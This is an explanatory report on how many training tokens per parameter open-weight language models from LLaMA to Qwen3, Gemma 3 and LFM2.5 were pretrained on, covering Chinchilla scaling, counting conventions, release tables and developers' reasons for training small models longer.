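# Training tokens per parameter in open-weight language models, from LLaMA to Llama 3 and Qwen

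## How tokens per parameter are counted

A language model's ratio of tokens per parameter is the number of tokens it processed in pretraining divided by the number of parameters it contains. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model reads and predicts. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and the number of parameters is the model's size. The ratio shows how much text a developer used relative to the size of the model. Among small open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters the developer offers for download, it has climbed steeply: about 150 for Meta's LLaMA 7B in 2023, about 1,875 for Llama 3 8B in 2024, and up to about 60,000 for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in 2025. Among the largest models it has risen much less. LLaMA 65B had about 21 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024,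 had about 39. (B stands for billion and T for trillion.)

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as converting a large body of text into tokens and training the model to predict each next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the error. The pretraining loss is the average of these errors, so lower is better. The ratio of tokens to parameters excludes tokens from later stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions.

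### The Chinchilla ratio

The usual reference point is 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who asked how a developer should spend a fixed training budget. The cost of training, in arithmetic operations, is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. About two of the six operations go on the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and the other four on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Since N and D multiply, a developer who doubles the size of the model on the same budget has to halve the tokens.

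Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 44 million to over 16B parameters, on 5B to 500B tokens. In one set of runs they fixed the compute budget at nine levels and varied the model size within each. At every level the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too few tokens. The best model size and the best token count each grew roughly with the square root of the compute budget, so the ratio between them stayed about constant. They estimated the best token count at 20.2B for a 1B model, 205.1B for a 10B model and 1.5T for a 67B model, or between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter.

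Chinchilla has 70B parameters and was trained on 1.4T tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Its training used the same amount of computation as that of the earlier Gopher, which has 280B parameters and was trained on 300B tokens, or about one per parameter. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The number 20 is softer than its fame suggests. Another of the team's methods fitted a formula to the final losses:

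L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor of text. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training. With this fit, the best model for Gopher's compute budget had 40B parameters. The compute formula then gives about 2.4T training tokens, or 60 per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the loss formula with code from a later replication and got an optimum near 20. The best ratio also seems to depend on the quality of the training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

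Under the same formula, training past the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter still lowers the loss. If N stays fixed and D grows, only the last term changes. It shrinks toward zero, so the loss falls by smaller and smaller amounts toward E + A/Nᵅ. Past the optimum, however, a larger model could have reached the same loss with less training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. Researchers call training beyond it overtraining, which does not imply that the model got worse.

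A developer may have good reason to use the extra compute in training. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), running a trained model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. The Chinchilla calculation does not include that saving.

### A worked example

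Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, list the model sold as "7B" with 6.7B parameters and 1.0T training tokens. Dividing by the nominal size gives

1.0T ÷ 7B ≈ 143

and dividing by the actual size gives

1.0T ÷ 6.7B ≈ 149.

A difference of 4% hardly matters when ratios across models differ a hundredfold. Other choices in the counting matter a good deal more.

### Which parameters to count

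The largest discrepancy comes from mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of most layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and routes each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671B total parameters and 37B active ones, on 14.8T tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That is 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, or 400 per active parameter, twenty times the Chinchilla ratio.

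The active count is the right one for estimating training compute. Multiplying 6 × 37B × 14.8T gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ that the research group Epoch AI lists for the model. Using 671B would overstate the compute 18 times. The total count is a better guide to how much the model can store and how much memory a user needs to run it. Neither count gives a ratio strictly comparable with 20 tokens per parameter, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived that ratio from dense models.

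In very small models, the parameter count also depends heavily on whether it includes the embedding table, which some researchers leave out. The table holds a list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary, so its size is the number of tokens in the vocabulary multiplied by the length of each list, called the model's width. According to figures reproduced by Schaeffer and colleagues, the smallest model in the Chinchilla study had a vocabulary of 32,168 and a width of 512, so the table took up about 16.5 million of its 44 million parameters. Leaving it out raises that model's tokens-per-parameter ratio by a factor of 1.6. In the study's largest model, which had 16B parameters, the table's share was 1%. In DeepSeek-V3 it is about 0.1%, or 0.93B parameters, according to the layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 also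 has a second table of the same size for turning its output back into tokens, whereas some small models use one table for both.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such details undermine the Chinchilla ratio. They found three plausible ways to count the original models' parameters, with counts up to 15.2% apart, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under each. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, which is roughly what including or excluding an embedding table does, had a larger effect. It made the optimal ratio rise or fall as the training budget grew.

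### Which tokens to count

Developers usually report tokens seen, which counts a document each time it is used in training, rather than unique tokens, which counts it once. Touvron and colleagues published the number of epochs, or full passes over the data, for each source in their 1.4T-token runs. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Source | Share of training | Epochs | Tokens seen | Unique tokens |
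|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 67.0% | 1.10 | 938B | 853B |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 15.0% | 1.06 | 210B | 198B |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 0.64 | 63B | 63B |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 63B | 26B |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 63B | 28B |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 1.06 | 35B | 33B |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 1.03 | 28B | 27B |
| All sources | 100% | | 1,400B | 1,228B |

LLaMA 65B was trained on 21.5 tokens per parameter, or 18.8 counting only unique tokens. The 7B model was trained on 1.0T tokens sampled in the same proportions, so only Wikipedia and the books were repeated, and its ratio drops from 149 to about 144 when only unique tokens are counted. Epoch AI lists LLaMA 65B at 22.4 because it multiplies an estimated dataset of 1.34T tokens by 1.09 epochs, which gives slightly more than the 1.4T that Touvron and colleagues state.

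These gaps are small because LLaMA repeated little of its data. A developer who trains on the same 1T tokens four times can report 4T, and the ratio based on total tokens is then four times the ratio based on unique tokens. Experiments have to determine how much repeated text helps. The Chinchilla ratio doesn't account for repetition because Hoffmann and colleagues kept all their runs under one epoch.

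The amount of text in a token also depends on the model family's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can cover the same text in fewer tokens. For Llama 3, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. Meta (2024) said the new tokenizer yields up to 15% fewer tokens than Llama 2's. At 15%, the 15T tokens of Llama 3 hold as much text as 17.6T Llama 2 tokens, and the ratio for the 8B model would be about 2,200 Llama 2 tokens per parameter instead of 1,875. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters. At LLaMA 7B's width of 4,096, going from 32,000 entries to 128,000 adds 393 million parameters to each embedding table. Having fewer tokens and more parameters lowers the ratio for the same text.

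Some developers report a token budget as "up to" a number, or give one figure for a whole family of models. Touvron and colleagues, for example, describe LLaMA's training dataset as roughly 1.4T tokens, but only the two largest models were trained on that many. Using 1.4T for the 7B model gives 209 tokens per parameter, but the actual ratio is 149. When a developer gives only a maximum for the family, the ratio calculated for any one size is an upper bound.

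Sources can report different token counts for the same model. Llama 2 is usually listed at 2T tokens, or 286 per parameter for the 7B model, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8T, or 257 per parameter. The count also depends on where pretraining is taken to end. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6T tokens, then added a separate stage to teach it to handle longer documents. DeepSeek did the same after training on 14.8T tokens. DeepSeek's extra stage took 119,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.66 million for the main run, so leaving it out changes the ratio little.

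### Inherited training

Tokens per parameter are hardest to count for models that were not trained from scratch. Meta's model card for *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3B version, lists 1.23B and 3.21B parameters and "up to 9T tokens" for both. Simply dividing tokens by parameters gives up to about 7,300 and 2,800 tokens per parameter.

According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made both models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, removing parts of the network in a single step and adjusting what was left. It then restored the lost performance by distillation, which trains a model to match a larger model's output probabilities, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as the teachers. Ordinary training shows the model only the token that came next, while distillation also gives it the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives, so the model may well learn more from each token.

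The 9T figure therefore leaves out the training of the larger model from which the small models were pruned, which used about 15T tokens. Adding the two figures would not correct the count, because pruning removed most of the larger model's parameters and nobody knows how to measure how many tokens' worth of learning remains in the rest. The ratio for these models covers only the training after pruning and is not comparable with the ratio for a model trained from random starting values.

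It is also unclear whether both sizes were trained on the full 9T tokens. The card lists 370,000 processor hours for the 1B model and 460,000 for the 3B, which is 24% more for a model 2.6 times as large. If both had trained on the same number of tokens, the compute formula would predict a much wider gap. Small models often use their hardware less efficiently, so the hours do not prove that the token counts differed, but they are a reason to keep "up to" before the 9T figure.

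### Ratios and multiples

Writers often express long training as a multiple of the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and readers can easily confuse this multiple with the model's own tokens per parameter. Llama 2 7B has 286 tokens per parameter, about 14 times the Chinchilla ratio, but Roberts and colleagues say it was trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio. They make the same mistake for Google's Gemma 7B (857 tokens per parameter, or 43 times the ratio) and Gemma 2 9B (889, or 44 times). The error is in a review of earlier work and does not affect their experiments, but a reader who relied on it would overstate the trend twentyfold. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) convert correctly in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, putting OLMo-7B, an open model trained on 2.46T tokens, at 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount and Llama 3 70B at over 10 times.

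Another weakness of multiples is that the baseline varies. Meta gave the compute-optimal amount for an 8B model as about 200B tokens, or 25 per parameter, without saying how it got that figure. The estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues imply closer to 164B tokens for an 8B model, and close to 200B for a 10B model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that Llama 3 8B was trained on 75 times the Chinchilla amount, as Willison reports in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. That multiple matches Meta's baseline, whereas a baseline of 20 tokens per parameter would give 94 times.

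From here on, this report calculates tokens per parameter by dividing the tokens seen in training by total parameters, including embeddings. For mixture-of-experts models, it also gives the ratio using active parameters.

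## What the release reports show, 2023 to 2026

Most developers publish a model's parameter and training token counts when they release it, in a technical report or on a model card, the information page that accompanies a downloadable model. The table below gives both counts and the number of tokens per parameter for releases from February 2023 to June 2026. Figures in parentheses are active parameters.

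| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Feb 2023 | 6.7B | 1.0T | 149 | |
| LLaMA 65B | Feb 2023 | 65.2B | 1.4T | 21 | |
| Llama 2 7B | Jul 2023 | 7B | 2.0T | 286 | |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 70B | 2.0T | 29 | |
| Qwen-72B | Nov 2023 | 72B | 3T | 42 | |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 8B | 15T | 1,875 | |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 70B | 15T | 214 | |
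| Qwen2 72B | Jun 2024 | 72.7B | 7T | 96 | |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jul 2024 | 2B | 2T | 1,000 | |
| Gemma 2 9B | Jun 2024 | 9B | 8T | 889 | |
| Gemma 2 27B | Jun 2024 | 27B | 13T | 481 | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sep 2024 | 1.23B | up to 9T | up to 7,300 | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sep 2024 | 3.21B | up to 9T | up to 2,800 | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sep 2024 | 72.7B | up to 18T | up to 248 | |
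| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 22 | 400 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Mar 2025 | 1B | 2T | 2,000 | |
| Gemma 3 4B | Mar 2025 | 4B | 4T | 1,000 | |
| Gemma 3 12B | Mar 2025 | 12B | 12T | 1,000 | |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 27B | 14T | 519 | |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 109B (17B) | about 40T | 367 | 2,353 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 400B (17B) | about 22T | 55 | 1,294 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | May 2025 | 0.6B | up to 36T | up to 60,000 | |
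| Qwen3 32B | May 2025 | 32B | up to 36T | up to 1,125 | |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | May 2025 | 235B (22B) | up to 36T | up to 153 | up to 1,636 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T (32B) | 15.5T | 16 | 484 |
| GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 355B (32B) | 23T | 65 | 719 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B (40B) | 28.5T | 38 | 713 |
| LFM2.5-350M | Mar 2026 | 0.35B | 28T | 80,000 | |
| LFM2.5-230M | Jun 2026 | 0.23B | 19T | 82,600 | |

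The Llama counts are Meta's own. Touvron and colleagues give those for LLaMA, and *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives those for its successor. Meta (2024) puts the Llama 3 figure at "15T+", so the true ratios for the 8B and 70B models are slightly higher than those in the table. The approximate Llama 4 counts come from the model card for Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. The counts for Gemma, Qwen3, Kimi and GLM come from developers' statements quoted by Tramel (2026), who keeps an online tally of prominent open-weight releases. Those for the earlier Qwen models come from Epoch AI.

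The ratios for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 need some caution. Alibaba reports a total of 36T tokens for the dataset behind all Qwen3 models but no separate count for each size, so the table lists it as a maximum. The Llama 3.2 figures cover only training after pruning.

### Models of the same size

Among models with 7B to 8B parameters, training tokens per parameter rose from 149 for LLaMA 7B to 1,875 for Llama 3 8B, a more than 12-fold increase in 14 months. Meta used 15 times as many tokens for a model 1.2 times as large. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-8B, from November 2023, had 475 tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI, and Google's Gemma 7B had 857.

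The increase then slowed. In Tramel's tally, IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, from October 2024, has 1,500 tokens per parameter. Falcon 3 7B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released that December, comes to 2,000 on its 14T tokens. Qwen3 8B reached up to 4,500 in 2025, about 2.4 times the ratio of Llama 3 8B a year earlier. (Tramel lists this Qwen3 model as 7B, which gives 5,143.)

Larger models show much the same rise when the comparison holds their size roughly constant:

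| Size | LLaMA, February 2023 | Later model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B to 8B | 149 | Qwen3 8B (2025): up to 4,500 | 30-fold |
| 13B to 14B | 77 | Qwen3 14B (2025): up to 2,571 | 33-fold |
| 32B to 33B | 43 | Qwen3 32B (2025): up to 1,125 | 26-fold |
| 65B to 73B | 21 | Qwen2.5 72B (2024): up to 248 | 12-fold |

The last row covers a shorter period than the others. Llama 3 70B had reached 214 tokens per parameter by April 2024, ten times the ratio of LLaMA 65B, so the ratio rose almost as fast at 70B as at 7B.

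These comparisons cover developers with very large token budgets, but others trained on fewer tokens. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B, released in February 2025, on up to 6T tokens, or 188 per parameter. It used about the same number for OLMo 3 32B, released that November. The Korean company LG went from 203 tokens per parameter for EXAONE 3.5 32B in December 2024 to 438 for EXAONE 4.0 32B seven months later. Both EXAONE ratios are well below that of Qwen3 32B.

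### The largest models

By contrast, the ratio less than doubled across the largest dense models in each of Meta's generations, from 21 tokens per parameter for LLaMA 65B to 29 for Llama 2 70B and 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. Between the first and the last, Meta increased training tokens 11-fold and parameters sixfold. The 405B model was trained on slightly more text than Llama 3 70B but had less than a fifth as many tokens per parameter.

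This trend differs from the one at fixed size because the largest models grew. A 70B model was Meta's largest in 2023 and a mid-sized one by the second half of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes 405B as about the compute-optimal size for Meta's training budget, and states that Meta trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal. The comparison also depends on waiting until a generation is complete, because from April to July 2024 the largest Llama 3 model available was the 70B, with a ratio of 214.

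Developers of the largest dense models first caught up with the Chinchilla ratio and then went moderately past it. In Epoch AI's table, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, both from 2022, had about 2 and 3 tokens per parameter, far below the ratio. Falcon-180B had 19 in September 2023, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B had 26 in June 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B had about twice the Chinchilla ratio.

Every model above 100B parameters that Tramel lists after July 2024 is a mixture-of-experts model, so whether the largest models have kept up the trend depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were trained on 22, 16 and 38 tokens per total parameter, no more than Meta's dense flagships, but on 400 to 713 tokens per active parameter, more than Llama 3 70B. Llama 4 Scout has a high ratio by either measure because Meta trained it on about 40T tokens, more than any other model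 in the table, although it is much smaller than Maverick.

A developer's second generation doesn't necessarily have a higher ratio than its first. The Chinese company Zhipu AI used 24% more tokens for GLM-5 than for GLM-4.5 but more than doubled the total parameters, so the ratio per total parameter fell from 65 to 38. The ratio per active parameter hardly changed. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, made Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) by training the 1T-parameter Kimi K2 on roughly 15T more tokens, which about doubled the ratio to 30 per total parameter. The added tokens included images as well as text, so the two Kimi ratios aren't fully comparable.

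### Token budgets within a family

When a developer trains every model size on the same number of tokens, the number of tokens per parameter is inversely proportional to the size. Qwen3 32B has 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3 0.6B, so it has 1/53 as many tokens per parameter. The 0.6B model therefore reaches up to 60,000 tokens per parameter without being trained on more text than the larger models.

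The Llama 3 generation followed nearly the same pattern, with about 15T tokens for every size. From the 8B to the 405B model, the number of parameters rises 51-fold and the ratio of tokens to parameters falls 48-fold. Google instead trained its smaller Gemma models on fewer tokens. Gemma 3 27B has 27 times the parameters of Gemma 3 1B and was trained on seven times the tokens, so their ratios differ by a factor of less than four. The 4B and 12B models have the same ratio, 1,000. In Gemma 2, the ratios of the smallest and largest models differ by a factor of two.

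The choice of token budget can affect the ratio of tokens to parameters more than the release date does. Gemma 3 1B came out in March 2025, two months before Qwen3 0.6B, and has 2,000 tokens per parameter, one-thirtieth of the Qwen3 model's maximum. The Qwen3 model's somewhat smaller size explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from a budget of up to 36T tokens, compared with 2T for Gemma 3 1B. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on 11T tokens, lies between them at about 6,500 tokens per parameter.

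A few developers have gone further and trained a small model on extra tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2 0.5B on 12T tokens, or about 24,000 per parameter, while the larger Qwen2 models got 7T. Liquid AI, an American company that makes small models for phones and other devices, has since passed Qwen3's figure. According to *LFM2.5-350M*, the company extended the pretraining of its 350M model from 10T to 28T tokens. The model's size did not change, so the increase from about 29,000 to 80,000 tokens per parameter came entirely from longer training.

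The record after that is uncertain because Liquid AI published two token counts for a still smaller model, announced in June 2026. The announcement, *LFM2.5-230M*, gives 19T tokens, or about 82,600 per parameter, and this count includes a stage that trained the model to handle longer documents. The model card, *LFM2.5-230M-Base*, gives 28T, or about 122,000 per parameter. The 28T figure matches the budget of the 350M model and may have been carried over from it. The table uses the lower figure.

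Models of these sizes can have very high ratios without using very large amounts of training compute. By the compute formula, training Qwen3 0.6B took at most about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, 1/53 of the amount for Qwen3 32B. That figure is about 50% more than Epoch AI lists for Llama 2 7B, a model more than ten times its size.

### Undisclosed token counts

Some developers release a model's parameters without saying how much text they trained it on. Tramel marks the token counts of five models from 2024 as undisclosed: xAI's Grok-1, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral Large 2, Cohere's Command-R+ and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large. All five have between 104B and 398B parameters, so the missing counts limit conclusions about the largest models more than conclusions about small ones.

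Epoch AI nevertheless lists ratios for two of them. It puts Grok-1 at 20 tokens per total parameter and 79 per active parameter, but labels the underlying token count speculative. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123B parameters, it gives 235 tokens per parameter. That would mean about 29T tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released the same month. If the estimate is right, Mistral trained the model at a far higher ratio than Meta used for its flagships.

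### Surveys of many models

Comparing individual releases can mislead, since it is easy to choose a pair that shows a steep rise or no change. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers a broader set. It reports an August 2025 analysis by Somala and Edelman, which found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. They put recent models at about 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

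Epoch AI's table covers March 2022 to July 2025 and consists mostly of large and mid-sized models. It includes only three dense models below 10B parameters, the latest from November 2023, and omits Llama 3 8B and all small Qwen models. The growth rate is therefore weak evidence about small models. Because it is calculated across models of different sizes, it can also change when developers release a different mix of sizes, even if they train models of each size on as many tokens as before.

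The growth rate also depends on whether the ratio uses active or total parameters. Fitting an exponential trend to the ratios in the table, which use active parameters, gives about the same rate that Epoch AI reports. Using total parameters gives about 2.3-fold growth per year. Leaving out the mixture-of-experts models gives about 3.4-fold, so the switch to that design does not by itself explain the growth in tokens per active parameter.

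The second survey is broader but has no time dimension. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, were testing a change to the design of language models and wanted to know how long developers train in practice. They collected 257 base models, meaning models as they stand after pretraining, whose reports state both parameters and tokens, and checked each count against its source. They found these medians:

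| Type and size | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, below 1B | about 6,800 |
| Dense, 1B to 10B | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10B to 100B | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 (per active parameter) |

The median dense model was trained at about 340 times the Chinchilla ratio below 1B parameters, 52 times from 1B to 10B and roughly 10 times from 10B to 100B. Judging by these medians, the extreme ratios of the smallest Qwen3 and Liquid AI models seem unusual even for their size. Repeated data alone does not explain the high ratios. Huang and colleagues point out that if the median model between 1B and 10B had gone through its data four times, it would still have seen 260 unique tokens per parameter.

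The size limits of the 10B–100B group are ten times those of the 1B–10B group, but its median ratio of tokens to parameters is one-fifth as high, so the larger models were trained on roughly twice as many tokens. Common practice therefore lies between using one token budget for all sizes, as in Qwen3, and increasing the budget in proportion to size.

The medians pool models from different years, including Llama 2 and Qwen3, so they cannot be used to measure how fast the ratio rose. They may also understate current practice, since Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B are both well above the median for their group. Leaving out models with undisclosed counts could raise or lower the medians. The survey has no median for dense models above 100B, so it cannot be used to test the finding that the ratio rose only modestly among the largest dense models. That finding is based on the few releases whose developers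 published their counts.

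## What developers said about longer training

Developers have trained small models past the compute-optimal point mainly to make them cheaper to run. Touvron and colleagues gave this reason for LLaMA in 2023. They argued that a large model may need less training compute to reach a given quality, but a smaller one trained for longer will eventually cost less overall.

Llama 3 8B shows how large the trade can be. By the compute formula, training it on 15T tokens took

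6 × 8B × 15T ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used to train the 8B model would train a model of about 77B parameters on about 1.5T tokens. The larger model would probably be better. But at two operations per parameter, it would need about 154 billion operations to generate each token, nearly ten times the 8B model's 16 billion.

Whether longer training saves computation overall depends on how much people use the model. If a hypothetical 8B model trained on 4.8T tokens were as good as a 24B model trained on 480B tokens, it would take about 1.6 × 10²³ more operations to train but save 32 billion operations on every token it processed. The savings would offset the extra training after about 5T tokens. With open-weight models, the developer pays for training and users pay for most of the running, so users get much of the saving.

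Meta made the same argument for Llama 3 8B and 70B. It works only if small models keep improving as training goes on.

### Continued improvement in the Llama models

Touvron and colleagues reported that LLaMA 7B was still improving after 1T tokens, five times the amount the Chinchilla study recommended for a 10B model. They published the training loss of all four LLaMA sizes and scores on several question-answering and common-sense benchmarks throughout training. On most benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell.

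LLaMA's developers named two exceptions to the improvement in benchmark scores during training. Scores on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, fluctuated so much that the developers thought the benchmark might be unreliable. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the 33B and 65B models performed about equally well throughout training. The 7B run ended at 1T tokens, so its curves show improvement only up to that point.

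For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues plotted the training loss of models with 7B to 70B parameters and saw no sign of saturation after 2T tokens. They chose 2T as a good trade-off between performance and cost, so the stopping point doesn't show where improvement would have ended. The 7B model scored 45.3% on MMLU, compared with 35.1% for LLaMA 7B, which had half as many training tokens. But the team had also cleaned the data more thoroughly, changed its mixture and doubled the length of text the model could handle.

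Meta's claim about Llama 3 was the strongest and had the least published evidence. According to its April 2024 announcement, the 8B and 70B models "continued to improve log-linearly" on up to 15T tokens, meaning that each doubling of the training tokens gave a roughly equal gain. Going from 7.5T to 15T would then help about as much as going from 200B to 400B, but would take about 38 times as many additional tokens.

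Meta included no curve in the announcement and did not specify whether loss or benchmark scores improved. If Meta meant loss, the pattern can't continue forever. Under the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, each doubling of the training data lowers the loss by somewhat less than the one before, although the difference could be hard to see over a few doublings. Meta also said that the 8B model kept improving on "two orders of magnitude" more data than the compute-optimal 200B tokens, but the actual multiple is 75.

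### The compute-optimal size for Llama 3 405B

These statements about long training do not apply to Meta's largest model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta chose its size. Meta trained models of 40M to 16B parameters on compute budgets of up to 10²² operations and found the best number of training tokens at each budget. It then fitted a curve to those results and extended it to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations planned for the largest model. The predicted optimum was 402B parameters and 16.55T tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The model Meta built has 405B parameters and was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, so by Meta's estimate it was not overtrained.

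The estimate itself is uncertain, because Meta extended the curve to a budget 3,800 times larger than any it had tested. The fitted formula is

best number of tokens = 0.29 × C⁰·⁵³

where C is the training budget in operations. With the constants as printed, it gives about 10.5T tokens, which implies a 605B model with 17 tokens per parameter. An exponent of about 0.538 would give the published 16.55T. Meta also found that the loss depended less on the exact balance between size and tokens as the budget grew, so a moderate error in the predicted size may have cost little.

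### Reports of small gains

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba's developers expanded their training data from 3T to 7T tokens, then relaxed their quality filter to get 12T. A model trained on the 12T dataset was not significantly better than one trained on 7T. The developers suspected that more data does not necessarily help, and used the 7T dataset for the larger models to limit costs.

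This result is a useful warning, but the report gives neither the scores nor the size of the model tested. The trial also changed the quality of the data as well as the quantity, because the stricter filter had rejected the extra 5T tokens. Going from 7T to 12T is less than one doubling, so even log-linear improvement would have brought only a modest gain. Alibaba still trained its smallest model, Qwen2 0.5B, on all 12T tokens. Training the 72B model on the extra text would have taken about 145 times as much compute as training the 0.5B model on it.

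Alibaba was more positive about its next generation, which it trained on up to 18T tokens. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says data scaling played "a crucial role" in developing the series. The team used Qwen2 models to filter the text, added synthetic text, and shifted the mix from overrepresented subjects such as e-commerce and entertainment toward science and technology. The two reports are compatible if additional text helps mainly when its quality does not decline.

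In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's developers argued that small models had improved largely through longer training, which brings only logarithmic gains. They wrote that the latest small models needed up to 15T tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1–2%. Meta's log-linear improvement is the same kind of curve, but Meta emphasized that performance was still rising, while Google emphasized how much data each further gain required. Google's developers also took the continued gains as evidence that small models were still undertrained.

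Google's comparison of base models gives some support to its complaint. Llama 3 8B averaged 61.9 on eight benchmarks and the first Gemma 7B averaged 62.4, although Llama 3 8B was trained on about two and a half times as many tokens. The two models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

Google turned to distillation, which Meta later used for its small Llama 3.2 models. In a test on 500B tokens, a 2B model trained in the ordinary way averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, while one distilled from a 7B model averaged 67.7. Distillation more than doubled the computation per token, because training a 2B model takes about 12 billion operations per token and running the 7B teacher adds about 14 billion. Google still trained for long runs, using distillation on 2T tokens for Gemma 2 2B and 8T for the 9B model.

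### Gains at the end of a run

Several developers reported large improvements late in training, but more tokens were only one of the causes. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters, usually falls toward the end of a run. Smaller steps make the parameters fluctuate less, which itself lowers the loss. For LLaMA and Llama 2, the learning rate fell gradually to 10% of its peak. A loss curve that is still falling at the end therefore reflects both more text and smaller steps.

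In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) published scores for their 1.7B model that show how much the final stage of training can matter. They held the learning rate constant for the first 10T tokens, then lowered it to zero over the last 1T.

| Average score after | 6T | 8T | 10T | 11T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 55.5 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 22.1 |
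| Code | 8.9 | 10.6 | 16.8 | 23.2 |
| Generative tasks | 31.5 | 31.3 | 34.7 | 36.1 |

The knowledge and reasoning score rose by 2.0 points between 6T and 10T tokens, then by 2.8 points in the last 1T. At the earlier rate of gain per doubling of tokens, the last 1T would have added only about 0.4 points, so most of the late gain must have had another cause. The mathematics score tripled in the same stage, when the developers added their best mathematics data. That data included a small amount of text derived from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark they used to test the model.

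Ben Allal and colleagues also found a benefit before the final stage. After 8T tokens, the model scored above chance on MMLU when it had to answer with the letter of the correct option, a format small models usually do poorly on. They suggested that long training can give small models abilities normally associated with larger ones. But the data mixture had changed at 6T tokens, so longer training may not be the only cause.

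Other developers have also combined higher-quality data with a falling learning rate late in training. The Qwen3 models were trained on over 30T tokens of general text, followed by about 5T tokens of higher-quality text with more science, code and reasoning. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team also lowered the learning rate faster during this second stage, but the report has no curves showing how much the models gained from it. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar plan, with 7T tokens at a constant learning rate and then 1.66T tokens of more strictly filtered text as the rate fell.

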